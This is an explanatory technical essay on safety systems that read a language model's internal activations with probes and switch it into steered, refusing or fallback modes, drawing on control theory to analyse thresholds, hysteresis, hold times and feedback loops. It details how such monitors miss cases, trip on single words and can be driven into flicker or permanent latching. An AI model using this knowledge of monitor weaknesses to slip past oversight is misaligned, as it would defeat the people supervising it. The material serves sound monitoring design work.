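# Thresholds, Exit Conditions and Smoothing for Safety Interventions Triggered by a Model's Internal State

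## How a reading of a model's internals can switch its behaviour

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Some safety systems read the model's internal activity while it writes. When the reading looks dangerous, they change what the model does next without stopping it. They can push its internal state in another direction, alter how it picks words, hand the conversation to a weaker model or run extra checks on the answer. The system's builders have to set the reading level that starts the intervention and the condition that ends it. They also have to choose how much to smooth the reading first, because it can change sharply from one token to the next.

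### From activations to a score

As a model processes a token, each of its layers computes a list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. These numbers are the model's activations, and many papers call the list a hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. The model normally uses these numbers and then discards them, according to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

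A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and outputs a score for some property, such as harmful intent. The model has already computed the numbers, so the probe adds very little computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that probes use about a million times less computation than monitors that are themselves language models. To build their probes, they had GPT-4o write example high-stakes and low-stakes requests, ran these through Llama-3.3-70B, recorded the activations at layer 31 of 80, and fitted the probes' weights to tell the two groups apart.

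The simplest kind is the linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function:

score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The x's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. For example, if a toy model has three activations, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, and a probe has weights 0.6, 0.3 and −0.4 and constant 0.15, the sum is 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.85. The logistic function turns 0.85 into a score of about 0.70. A sum of zero gives exactly 0.50. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses nearly this form, without the constant, to predict whether a model is about to call an external tool.

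A probe's score of 0.70 can be read as a 70% chance only if the probe is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the cases it scores at 0.70 have the property. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes were imperfectly calibrated. A threshold copied from one probe to another may therefore correspond to a quite different probability.

### From a score to a decision

The last step is to compare the score with a threshold, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) writes as τ. When the score exceeds τ, the system can "run a misuse mitigation instead of naively continuing generation". Raising τ reduces false alarms but increases missed cases. Google DeepMind drew on this work for the probes it deployed in Gemini.

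Current probes miss many high-stakes texts when the threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. When McKenzie and colleagues set it so that 1% of low-stakes texts triggered it, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. A single word could also cause a false alarm. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question with "emergency" deleted. They concluded that neither the probes nor most of the alternatives could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects the user, though higher false-alarm rates are tolerable if an alarm only leads to further review.

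The 1% there is a false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that trigger the intervention, and it means little unless we know whether a case is a token or a conversation. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that if each reading has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the readings are independent, a harmless task has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten readings (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and a 64% chance over twenty. Readings on successive tokens are far from independent, so the true rate for a response is usually lower than this formula gives, but it can be anywhere between the rate for one reading and that rate times the number of readings.

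### What the system can do short of blocking

Steering changes a model's activations directly. The basic version adds a fixed vector v to the activations h at a chosen layer, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers usually get v by averaging activations over examples of the behaviour they want and subtracting the average over examples of the behaviour they don't. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) measure how closely the activations align with a direction that marks, for example, hate speech, and add v only when the alignment passes a threshold.

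A probe's score can also set the strength of an intervention instead of switching it on or off. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) uses the score at each token as the strength, so a score of 0.1 moves the activations a tenth of the way to their steered value and 0.9 moves them nine tenths. This design has no threshold for the score to hover around, but the strength still follows every jump in the score. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) combines either a switch or a scaled strength with a separate on-off decision for each of the thousands of numbers in the list. It makes these decisions again at every token, regardless of the earlier ones.

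Altered decoding changes the step that turns activations into words, without changing the activations themselves. In Han, Qian and colleagues' *SafeSwitch* (2025), one probe estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and another estimates the probability that the model will comply. If the product of these probabilities exceeds 0.5, the system replaces the model's final layer with one trained to refuse and explain why. This reduced harmful outputs by about 80% on the paper's safety benchmarks.

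Fallback hands the request to another, usually less capable, model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes this for a commercial product. Added checks keep the same model but examine its answer a second time. In the design that Anthropic describes, a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Because the probe's alarm triggers a second check rather than a refusal, the system can tolerate more false alarms from the probe.

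### Two modes, two rules

Blocking needs only a rule for when to start, because once the system has refused the request or closed the account, there is no altered behaviour to end. OpenAI's *Safety checks* makes the same distinction between an "initial, lower-consequence intervention", in which the user waits while a check runs, and a complete block on that user's access. With steering, altered decoding or fallback, the conversation continues, and the system has to produce the next token in either its normal or its altered mode. Somebody therefore has to decide when, if ever, the intervention ends.

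The simplest picture has two modes and an arrow each way:

```
             score at or above entry threshold
   NORMAL  ------------------------------------>  INTERVENTION
           <------------------------------------
               score below exit threshold
```

The entry threshold is the score at which the intervention starts, and the exit threshold is the score below which it may end. An episode is the period from start to end. If the two thresholds are equal, the current score alone determines the mode. Setting the exit threshold lower creates a gap, equal to the entry threshold minus the exit threshold, within which the mode depends on earlier scores. With entry at 0.70 and exit at 0.50, a conversation that scores 0.60 stays in whichever mode it was already in, normal or steered. Engineers call this dependence on earlier scores hysteresis, and most household thermostats use it too.

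Suppose a probe gives these scores over ten steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Single threshold, 0.70 | off | on | off | on | off | on | off | off | off | off |
| Entry 0.70, exit 0.50 | off | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | off | off |

With a single threshold of 0.70, the intervention switches on and off three times, for one step each time. With the exit threshold lowered to 0.50, it switches on and off only once but stays on for seven steps. The score never rose above 0.74 and never fell far below 0.70 until the eighth step, so the six switches under the single threshold reflect small fluctuations and probably no real change in the conversation.

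This kind of rapid switching is called flicker, or chattering in engineering. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) describes an index of degenerating text, built from signals such as the model's attention, and counts how often an alert on that index flips during one generation. Replacing the single threshold with a hysteresis rule cut the flips by more than 91% on every dataset. However, a system can also achieve a low flip count by staying in one mode.

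Leaving an intervention on can make a model's answers worse. Lee and colleagues show a small model that, under constant steering towards refusal, declines to name two countries that use the euro. In *HALMES*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that altering the decoding at every step can spoil correct answers, so they use two thresholds to turn the alteration on and off. In the ten-score example, the steadier rule adds four steps, more than doubling the time the user spends with the altered model. Those steps provide protection if the danger was real throughout, but are wasted if it was a false alarm.

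### Other ways to steady the switch

Another remedy, besides a gap, is a hold time, the shortest time the system must stay in a mode before it may switch again (control theorists call it dwell time). *VERS* (2026) uses a hold time to keep steering off rather than on. Steering is normally on, to shorten a model's reasoning, and a probe turns it off when the model may be about to make a useful check. Each time the probe's score passes its threshold, steering stays off at that point in the reasoning and at the next three where it could act. The probe fired at 12.1% of the points where steering could act, but 27.8% of all points were left unsteered, so the hold time accounted for many of the unsteered points.

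A latch stays on until a person or a separate event resets it. In Lee and colleagues' system, once the condition fires, steering applies to every later token of that response, with no rule for turning it off. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method that computes its gate even earlier, at the last token of the user's prompt, and reuses that value for the whole answer. Both designs prevent the gate from switching on and off repeatedly within a response, but neither can correct a false alarm before the response ends.

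Smoothing works on the score instead of the switch. A common form is the exponential moving average, or EMA, a running average in which older scores count for steadily less. Kramár and colleagues describe a version that starts at zero and at each token takes half the new reading plus half the previous average. The ten scores come out differently under each remedy:

| Rule | Steps under intervention | Switches |
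|---|---|---|
| Single threshold, 0.70 | 3 (steps 2, 4 and 6) | 6 |
| Entry 0.70, exit 0.50 | 7 (steps 2 to 8) | 2 |
| Single threshold, hold time of four steps | 5 (steps 2 to 6) | 2 |
| Single threshold on the EMA | 1 (step 6) | 2 |
| Latch at 0.70 | 9 (steps 2 to 10) | 1 |

The EMA reacts four steps late and only just reaches 0.70, though it appears to have the lowest overhead. It is also fragile, because starting the average at the first score, 0.62, instead of at zero makes it cross the threshold four times and brings back part of the flicker.

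An alarm that only notifies someone, without holding the model in a mode, can use the same two levels differently. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) compares two alarms on a modelled "frustration" score for an AI agent. The first fires whenever the score is above 0.7, and in one test condition it fired on 18% to 82% of the agent's actions. The second fires only when the score rises through 0.7 and cannot fire again until the score drops below 0.5. It fired once in the same condition.

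### When the intervention changes its own signal

The ten-score example assumes that the scores stay the same whether or not the system intervenes. Steering breaks that assumption because it changes the activations that a probe may read next. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues point out that later layers in their design receive activations that earlier layers have already steered. The effect is mild there, because a successfully steered activation gets a lower score and so receives less steering. With an on-off switch, the intervention could instead turn on and off repeatedly. Steering lowers the score enough to end the intervention, but the underlying danger remains, so the score rises again and steering restarts. A wide gap between the on and off thresholds slows this cycle but does not necessarily stop it.

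In the opposite case, runaway triggering, an intervention keeps itself on or sets itself off again because it or its traces raise the score. A refusal that repeats the dangerous words could do this if the monitor reads the model's own output. Traces of the original trigger can have a similar effect even when the intervention adds nothing. Anthropic warns users who switch back after a fallback that their earlier request, still in the conversation, may trigger another. Lowering the exit threshold reduces flicker but makes this problem worse. If the transcript keeps the score at 0.60, the score will never fall below an exit threshold of 0.50, and the intervention will stay on.

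Evidence on how to choose these settings comes from mathematical results in control theory and statistics, experiments on language models and agents, and records of systems in daily use, including commercial chatbots, factory alarms, hospital monitors and internet routers. Only some of this evidence concerns monitors that read activations. The frustration score in *Bistable by Construction* is a model of an agent's state and involves no probe. Anthropic's account of fallback describes classifiers that check each request and everything the model reads, such as files and search results, but does not specify whether they use activations. The arithmetic of thresholds applies fairly well across different signals, but how noisy a probe's score is, and how strongly an intervention feeds back into it, must be measured on the particular model.

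## What control theory shows about two thresholds and hold times

Engineers used two thresholds to prevent flicker long before language models existed. In 1938 the American biophysicist Otto Schmitt published a vacuum-tube circuit, now called a Schmitt trigger, that uses an upper and a lower threshold to turn a wavering voltage into a steady high or low output. The rule from the ten-score example, with entry at 0.70 and exit at 0.50, is a Schmitt trigger in software.

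A household thermostat follows the same rule. Set to 20 °C, it might start the heating at 19 and stop it at 21. Suppose the room warms by 1 °C every 10 minutes with the heating on and cools by 1 °C every 20 minutes with it off. The heating then runs for 20 minutes and stays off for 40. If the two thresholds were only half a degree apart, the full cycle would take 15 minutes instead of 60. The heating never settles because it warms the room towards the next switch-off. The gap between the thresholds stops a jittery thermometer from toggling the boiler, but it only lengthens the cycle that the heating itself causes. Control theory has a simple and general result for jitter, but its results for systems that respond to their own switching need much stronger assumptions.

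### How many switches a gap allows

Suppose a monitor's score equals a true signal plus an error, and the error never exceeds e in either direction. Call the gap h. When the intervention starts, the score is at or above the entry threshold, so the true signal is no lower than the entry threshold minus e. When the intervention ends, the score is at or below the exit threshold, so the true signal is no higher than the exit threshold plus e. In between, the true signal must have fallen by at least h − 2e. The same reasoning applies to the climb from an exit to the next entry. As long as h is greater than 2e, every switch after the first therefore uses up at least h − 2e of real movement, and the number of switches N obeys

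N ≤ 1 + V / (h − 2e)

where V is the signal's total movement, the sum of all its rises and falls from step to step. With e = 0.06 and h = 0.20, each switch after the first needs 0.08 of movement. If the true signal moves by 0.8 in total, there is enough for ten of these, so the limit is 11 switches.

Widening the gap helps a great deal just above 2e and much less after that. It also delays the exit. The last column below shows this delay, assuming that once the danger has passed, the true signal falls by 0.02 per token from the entry threshold to the exit threshold.

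| Gap h | Movement needed per switch | Most switches possible | Tokens to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | no limit | 6 |
| 0.14 | 0.02 | 41 | 7 |
| 0.16 | 0.04 | 21 | 8 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.28 | 0.16 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.44 | 0.32 | 3 | 22 |

*Eureka* (Wong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proves this bound for an AI system that works on long research tasks. A controlling agent decides whether a group of related subtasks should stay with general-purpose workers or get a specialised sub-agent with its own memory and tools. Creating and removing sub-agents costs money, so switching back and forth is expensive. The controller estimates the net value of having the sub-agent, creates it when the estimate reaches an upper threshold and removes it at a lower one. The paper also shows that if the true value can change by at most ρ per step, two opposite switches must be at least (h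 − 2e)/ρ steps apart, rounded up. With the numbers above and ρ = 0.02, that is four steps. With a single threshold, if the true value sits exactly on it, errors that alternate between +e and −e make the controller switch at every step, however small e is.

Wong and colleagues also analyze what happens when the gap between the two thresholds is too wide. If staying in the wrong mode adds at least a fixed loss at each step, the total loss grows in proportion to the delay in switching, so they want experiments to report delay alongside the number of switches. Their own experiment measured false promotions and execution costs when creating sub-agents for 30,000 groups of subtasks. Their cost-aware rule had a false-promotion rate of 0.04%, against 14.90% for a rule that considered only complexity. This is evidence that the controller estimates value well, but it doesn't test the bound on the number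 of switches, which rests on the proof.

### When the noise has no limit

The proof requires an upper bound on the probe's error. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the error can't exceed 1, but with that bound the gap between the two thresholds would have to be wider than 2, which is impossible. A smaller bound is hard to defend because the single word "emergency" was enough to set off McKenzie and colleagues' probe, and any long text may contain a few words like that.

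A few large errors weaken the bound without destroying it. Suppose K tokens in a text have errors larger than e. Each of them can spoil the argument for at most two intervals, the one since the previous switch and the one before the next. The limit therefore rises by at most 2K:

N ≤ 1 + 2K + V / (h − 2e)

In a 1,000-token answer where 1% of tokens have errors above 0.06, K is 10 and the limit rises from 11 to 31 switches. In an answer ten times as long, with the same error rate and total movement, the limit is 211. Noise can cause more switches in longer text, even if the true signal stays still, because the errors occur at a rate per token.

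The switching rate rises very steeply with noise. Suppose entry is at 0.70, exit is at 0.50, and the true signal is fixed at 0.60, where this rule switches most often. Suppose also that the errors are independent and normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the mode switches about once in 2,300 tokens. With 0.05, it switches about once in 44. Widening the gap to 0.30 around the same centre reduces the rate at 0.05 to about once in 740. With a single threshold and the true signal sitting on it, the mode switches every second token on average at either noise level. These figures are not forecasts, because real errors on neighbouring tokens are correlated, since the tokens share nearly all their context. But they show that a gap chosen on text with little noise could fail badly on text that is only somewhat noisier.

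The same gap also gives different protection against noise at different score levels. The logistic function that turns a linear probe's weighted sum into a score flattens differences near 0 and 1. An error of 0.3 in the sum shifts a score of 0.70 by about 0.06 but a score of 0.95 by only about 0.015. Scores of 0.95 and 0.90 are 0.75 apart on the sum, nearly as far as the 0.85 between scores of 0.70 and 0.50. If the noise is already in the sum, it is therefore better to set the gap on the sum. A designer who copies a gap of 0.20 from a threshold of 0.70 to one of 0.95 would make the intervention much slower to end than the noise requires.

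### Hysteresis switching in adaptive control

Adaptive control deals with machines whose exact behaviour the designer doesn't know. In one approach, the designer prepares several controllers, each suited to one possible model of the machine, and a supervisor chooses among them while the machine runs. In the early 1990s, Stephen Morse, David Mayne and Graham Goodwin developed hysteresis switching, in which the supervisor replaces the current controller only when another looks better by a set margin.

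For years, proofs that such systems work depended on showing that the switching eventually stops. In 1999 Hespanha and Morse pointed out in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* that it hardly ever stops when there is noise. Switching had been proved to stop despite noise only for algorithms that were given a limit on the noise in advance or estimated one as they ran, and these usually behaved badly before they settled, even without noise. Hespanha and Morse set out to prove something easier, that the switching is slow on average and that this is enough for the system to work.

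In their design, each candidate model predicts the machine's output, and the supervisor keeps a running total of each model's squared errors. Old errors fade from the total at rate 2λ, much as old scores do in an exponential moving average. The supervisor switches when the current model's total is at least (1 + g) times the best rival's. With g = 0.5, a model with a total of 3.0 stays in use until a rival's total is 2.0 or less. Because the margin is a ratio, it works equally well for large and small errors.

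The average time between switches is then at least ln(1 + g)/(2λk), where k is the number of candidates. With two candidates, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, this lower bound is about 10 time units. Halving λ, which gives the totals a longer memory, doubles this bound, as does raising g to 1.25. In this setting, more smoothing and a wider margin have the same effect on the guaranteed maximum rate of switching.

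Larger noise doesn't change this rate and only raises a separate allowance for bursts of switching. The noise must have some limit, but the designer doesn't need to know it, which improves on the counting bound. To get this result, Hespanha and Morse assume that the machine is linear and that one of a finite list of models describes it exactly.

They also explain that designers of nonlinear systems had mostly avoided fixed hold times because, if a wrong controller has to stay for the whole hold, the machine's state can grow without limit before the hold ends. A safety intervention has a milder version of this problem when the normal mode has a hold time, because the system can't respond to danger that appears just after an intervention ends until the hold runs out. Applying the hold only to the intervention avoids this, but every intervention triggered by a false alarm then lasts at least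 as long as the hold.

### Slow enough on average

A fixed hold time forbids any two switches closer together than T. An average dwell time is looser. It requires that between any two moments s and t the number of switches N(t, s) satisfies

N(t, s) ≤ N0 + (t − s)/T

The constant N0, the chatter bound, allows for bursts of switches. With T = 28 tokens and N0 = 3, any stretch of 280 tokens can contain at most 13 switches, but three of them may come on successive tokens.

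To find out how long T must be, control theorists use a stability measure, also called a Lyapunov function. This is a number that is zero when the system is at rest and positive otherwise, and each mode has its own. Two constants matter:

- r is the measure's decay rate within a mode. After t steps without a switch, the measure is at most e^(−rt) times its starting value.
- m is the most by which a switch can worsen the measure. The system's state doesn't jump at a switch, but the new mode's measure may give the same state a value up to m times higher.

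After t steps and N switches, the measure is at most m^N × e^(−rt) times its initial value. Replacing N with its limit, N0 + t/T, gives

m^N0 × e^(−(r − ln(m)/T) t)

This shrinks to zero whenever T is greater than ln(m)/r. Hespanha and Morse prove that a long enough T exists. *Investigating Average Dwell-Time Constraints on Multiple Lyapunov Functions for Switched Linear Systems* (Andersen and Hafstein, 2025) states the explicit rule, adapted from a 2003 textbook by Daniel Liberzon.

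If a switch can quadruple the measure (m = 4) and the measure decays at r = 0.05 per token, then T must exceed 1.386/0.05, or about 28 tokens, the time the decay takes to reduce the measure to a quarter and so cancel one switch. At T = 28, the bound takes about 1,400 tokens to halve, compared with about 27 tokens at T = 56. The burst allowance also means the measure can rise before it declines, by a factor of up to m^N0, which is 64 when N0 = 3. The theorem guarantees stability only in the long run. If the measure stood for the harm in a model's output, a rise of that size at the start would be unacceptable whatever happened later.

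It also matters whether T is a strict minimum or an average. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, give a counterexample in which a hold time guarantees stability as a strict minimum but not as an average. They also construct a switching record whose bursts keep getting longer but also rarer. The whole record averages at most one switch per T, yet no fixed N0 covers all the bursts. A log therefore has to satisfy the inequality in every window to have an average dwell time in the sense that the theorems need, and dividing its length by its number of switches doesn't check this.

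### How two stable modes can be unstable together

It may seem odd that switching could do any harm if both modes are stable. Andersen and Hafstein use a pair of modes from Liberzon's textbook that shows how it happens. The system is a point (x, y) moving in a plane, and x′ and y′ are the speeds at which its coordinates change:

- Mode 1: x′ = −0.1x − y and y′ = 2x − 0.1y
- Mode 2: x′ = −0.1x − 2y and y′ = x − 0.1y

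In either mode alone, the point spirals in towards the origin. Each full turn takes about 4.4 time units and reduces the point's distance from the origin to 64% of what it was. The spiral is stretched vertically in mode 1 and horizontally in mode 2.

The point starts on the horizontal axis, at distance 1 from the origin, with the system in mode 1. A quarter turn later it is on the vertical axis, where mode 1's path bulges outward, and its distance is 1.27. If the system stays in mode 1, the next quarter turn brings the point back in. If the system switches to mode 2, whose path bulges along the horizontal axis, the next quarter turn multiplies the distance by 1.27 again. With a switch at every quarter turn, the distance reaches 2.57 after four quarter turns and keeps growing, although the system is in a stable mode at every moment.

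The switches in this example come every 1.1 time units, which is too fast. A suitable measure for the pair can at most double at a switch and decays at a rate of 0.2, so the rule requires T to be above ln(2)/0.2, or about 3.5. Andersen and Hafstein's computer search also gives about 3.5, while an earlier method required at least 4.5. In their second example, the earlier method required an average dwell time of 17.0 for one pair of modes when it used quadratic measures. The new search reduced this to 1.15 for the same pair, and piecewise linear measures reduced it to zero, meaning that there is no limit on how often the system can switch. The rule gives a dwell time that is long enough, but it can be far longer than necessary if the measure is poorly chosen.

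### A valve that two thresholds do not always settle

Corli, Moreti and colleagues (2026), in *One-way pressure-independent valves with hysteresis and chattering*, study a mechanical switch that changes the thing it responds to. Their valve sits in a gas pipe and tries to deliver a flow of 3 units. It opens when the greatest flow it could deliver rises above an upper threshold and closes when that flow falls below a lower one. They simulated a rapidly oscillating supply under four settings:

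| Closes below | Opens above | Switches | Total variation of the flow at the valve | Accumulated deviation from target while open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 101 | 303 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 25.7 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1 | 25.0 | 0.059 |

Using two thresholds cut the number of switches from 101 to 1, and the lower threshold alone was enough to do this. However, the valve opened once and never closed during the simulation. A safety intervention that behaved this way would never end once triggered. Between the second row and the last, total variation also fell much less than the number of switches. This is because, with a closing threshold of 2, the valve stays open while the flow varies between 2 and 3, and these smaller movements within one mode replace some of the movement that switching caused.

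From some starting states, two thresholds don't stop the valve from chattering. In one simulation, Corli and colleagues set the thresholds at 2 and 4 and let gas arrive faster than sound with a flow of 1.95. The valve kept opening and closing, and the oscillations grew. Under the model's equations, the valve closes because the flow of 1.95 is below 2. Gas then builds up against it, and the flow it could deliver jumps to about 4.15, which is above 4, so it opens. While it is open, 3 units leave for every 1.95 that arrive, so the built-up gas drains and the valve closes again.

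Closing the valve therefore moves its own input across the entire gap. The counting bound still holds, but it gives no protection because each switch moves the input far enough to trigger the next. A gap prevents this kind of chattering only if it is wider than the jump that a switch produces. Moving the two thresholds further apart shrinks the set of starting states that lead to persistent chattering. The set disappears only in the limit where the closing threshold is zero and an open valve stays open at any flow, however far below its target. From other starting states, the valve was briefly unstable and then stayed open.

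This evidence comes from a mathematical model and simulations, not a physical valve. In the persistent case, the numerical method also fails to conserve the gas, so the growth of the oscillations is less certain than the instability.

### What carries over to a language model

The counting bound also applies to a monitor's scores, because it is arithmetic about a sequence of numbers and doesn't depend on what produces them. If e is set to zero and V is the total movement of the measured score, including noise, then N ≤ 1 + V/h for any scores, with no assumption about the noise. The ten scores in the earlier example move by 0.66 in total, so with a gap of 0.20 the limit is four switches, and the actual number was two. An engineer can compute this limit for any gap from logged scores. The limit will be loose on long texts, since noise adds to V at every token, but smoothing tightens it by reducing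 that movement. Logs made with the intervention off are a fair guide only for a monitor that just notifies someone. An intervention that changes the text or the activations also changes V, as happens with the valve.

The minimum spacing between switches carries over less well because it depends on a limit to how far the true signal can move in one step. A new user message or a web page the model has just opened can make a harmless conversation dangerous at once. If the signal can move by 1 in a single step, the formula guarantees a spacing of only one step, which gives no protection. A hold time written into the software sets the spacing directly.

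A language model meets almost none of the conditions that the stability theorems require. Nobody knows a stability measure for one, which would have to be a number that falls by a predictable fraction with each token in both the normal and altered modes. Della Rossa and Tanwani, like the others, assume that all modes share one resting state, and it isn't clear what that would be for a conversation. The decay rate r also assumes that the influence of earlier states fades. But a language model's state includes the text so far, and its attention mechanism can draw on a sentence from thousands of tokens ago as directly as on the last one. Text written during an intervention can therefore keep influencing the model long after the intervention ends, which complicates any decision to return to normal.

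The figure of 28 tokens therefore only illustrates the formula and is not suitable as a hold time. The two spirals are also an analogy, but researchers could test it by comparing answers from a model that alternates between normal and steered generation with answers from the same model held in each mode throughout. If the alternating answers were worse than both, switching itself would be doing harm, which would be a reason to limit it besides the annoyance of flicker.

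Software can also enforce the average-dwell-time inequality as a budget, by counting switches and blocking any that would bring the number between times s and t above N0 + (t − s)/T. This limit holds for any model and any noise, but it doesn't make the output stable or safe. The designer must also choose which state the system stays in when the budget runs out. In a safety system that would normally be the intervention, so a tight budget replaces flicker with longer interventions.

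## When it is safe to return to normal

In the ten-score example, the intervention ended when the score fell below 0.50. That rule treats stopping as simply the reverse of starting, but the risks differ. Starting unnecessarily makes some answers worse, while stopping too early removes the intervention from a model that was heading for trouble a few tokens earlier. The score used to justify stopping was also measured while the intervention was active. Engineers who build aircraft and robots have worked on the same problem, and their best rule for stopping depends on what could go wrong before the next check.

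### An advanced controller and a trusted backup

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module monitors the system and switches between two controllers. The advanced controller performs well, but nobody can prove that it is safe. The backup controller performs worse but is simple enough to verify.

Sha illustrated the principle with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). A fast program, too complex to verify, sorts the list first. A small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, a verified bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

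A decision module often can't tell whether a controller's command is correct, so Simplex uses an easier test. It lets the command through if the backup could still recover the system afterward. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within limits that a simpler controller, derived from the older 747, can handle.

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup can recover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it as a set of safe states that the system never leaves while the backup is in charge. The system has to switch to the backup before reaching the edge of this region, because it keeps moving between checks. A common method is to shrink the region by the system's maximum speed multiplied by the time between checks.

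### What could happen before the next check

Much of the work on Simplex covered only the switch to the backup. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, added a rule for switching back. Its decision module runs every Δ seconds and uses two regions. The safe region contains every state the robot is allowed to be in, such as every position clear of obstacles. The "safer" region is a stricter one inside it.

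- The backup takes over if the robot could leave the safe region within 2Δ, whatever the advanced controller does.
- The advanced controller returns only when the robot is in the safer region.

A system's reachable set is the set of states it could get to in a given time. The rule looks ahead by 2Δ because up to Δ may pass before the next check, and up to another Δ before the backup acts. For the same reason, the safer region may include only states from which nothing the advanced controller does could take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ. Desai and colleagues prove that if the backup also keeps the robot safe indefinitely, the robot never leaves the safe region. If the backup also always brings the robot into the safer region eventually, the intervention is guaranteed to end.

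For example, a cart might move towards a wall at up to 2 metres per second, with a check every half second and a backup controller that can stop it at once. The cart can cover 2 metres in 2Δ, or one second, so the backup takes over when the wall is less than 2 metres away. SOTER's conditions would also let the advanced controller resume at 2 metres. It might then drive straight at the wall, and the backup would have to take over again at the next check.

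In one of their drone experiments, Desai and colleagues put the two boundaries in the same place. Their proof guarantees the advanced controller only one period in control, and they warn that a large safer region makes repeated switching more likely. A stricter rule, which returns control only where the system is sure to stay safe for nΔ, guarantees the advanced controller at least n − 1 periods. For the cart, returning at 5 metres means n = 5 and at least two seconds in normal mode. This works like a hold time, except that the decision module keeps checking and can still intervene if the cart moves faster than assumed.

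The drone's battery rule had a much wider gap between its entry and exit conditions. The backup controller landed the drone when the charge might soon be too low for a safe landing, and the advanced controller resumed control only when the charge was above 85%. Since a drone can't recharge in the air, this rule was close to a latch.

On a test course, the drone took 10 seconds with the advanced controller alone, 24 with the backup alone, and 14 with SOTER switching between them. The advanced controller alone could collide with obstacles. In 104 hours of simulated flight, a backup took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, and the advanced controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. There were also 34 crashes, and in each one the decision module had switched correctly but the computer didn't run the backup in time. The proof assumes that the backup runs in time, so the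 crashes don't contradict the proof. A safety monitor would have the same weakness if its steering started a few tokens late.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) use separate boundaries for starting and ending a recovery in a robot that must stay within a metre of its path. A backup takes over when the robot is about to leave a large recoverable region. Normal control resumes only inside a smaller region around the path, which they shrink further by a fixed ratio to prevent chattering. They preferred this to a fixed hold time, which they considered too conservative. They also use several backups. During a recovery, the system may switch only to a backup with a shorter worst-case recovery time, so four backups allow at most three switches. A language-model system could order its interventions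 similarly and allow only escalation within an episode.

The reachability calculation works for a monitor's score if there is a limit on how fast the score can rise. Suppose a score of 0.90 is unacceptable, the score rises by at most 0.05 per token, and a check runs at every token. The intervention should start when the score exceeds 0.80. If the system returns to normal mode only at 0.60 or below, it will stay there for at least five tokens. But a new user message can raise the score faster than the limit, and a rule that allowed for this would never permit a return. One solution is to check each new message before the model writes anything, and assume the limit holds only while the model is generating tokens.

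The guarantee doesn't carry over to language models. Nobody has proved that a steered model or a weaker fallback model stays safe, and a model can't take back dangerous instructions the user has already read.

### When steering lowers the score

SOTER's drone doesn't appear to be further from a wall just because the backup is flying it. A probe that reads steered activations has no such independence. Call the score that it would give without the intervention the raw score. Suppose the raw score is 0.80, steering lowers the reading by 0.40, entry is at 0.70 and exit is at 0.50:

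| Check | Mode | Reading | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | 0.80 | start steering |
| 2 | steered | 0.40 | stop steering |
| 3 | normal | 0.80 | start steering |
| 4 | steered | 0.40 | stop steering |

The cycle repeats forever, and the unsteered model writes half the tokens even though the danger never changes. As with the gas valve, each switch moves the reading by more than the gap between the two thresholds. Any raw score from 0.70 up to 0.90 is high enough to start the intervention, and steering then lowers the reading enough to end it.

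The cycle stops if the exit threshold is no higher than the entry threshold minus the amount by which steering lowers the score, here 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. Steering then ends only when the raw score is below 0.70. But an exit at 0.30 leaves no gap between the raw scores that start and end steering, so noise near 0.70 will make steering flicker on and off, as it would with a single threshold. Restoring a gap of 0.20 requires an exit at 0.10. If steering lowered the score by 0.60, the same gap would require an exit at −0.10, which no score can reach, so the intervention would become a latch and never turn off.

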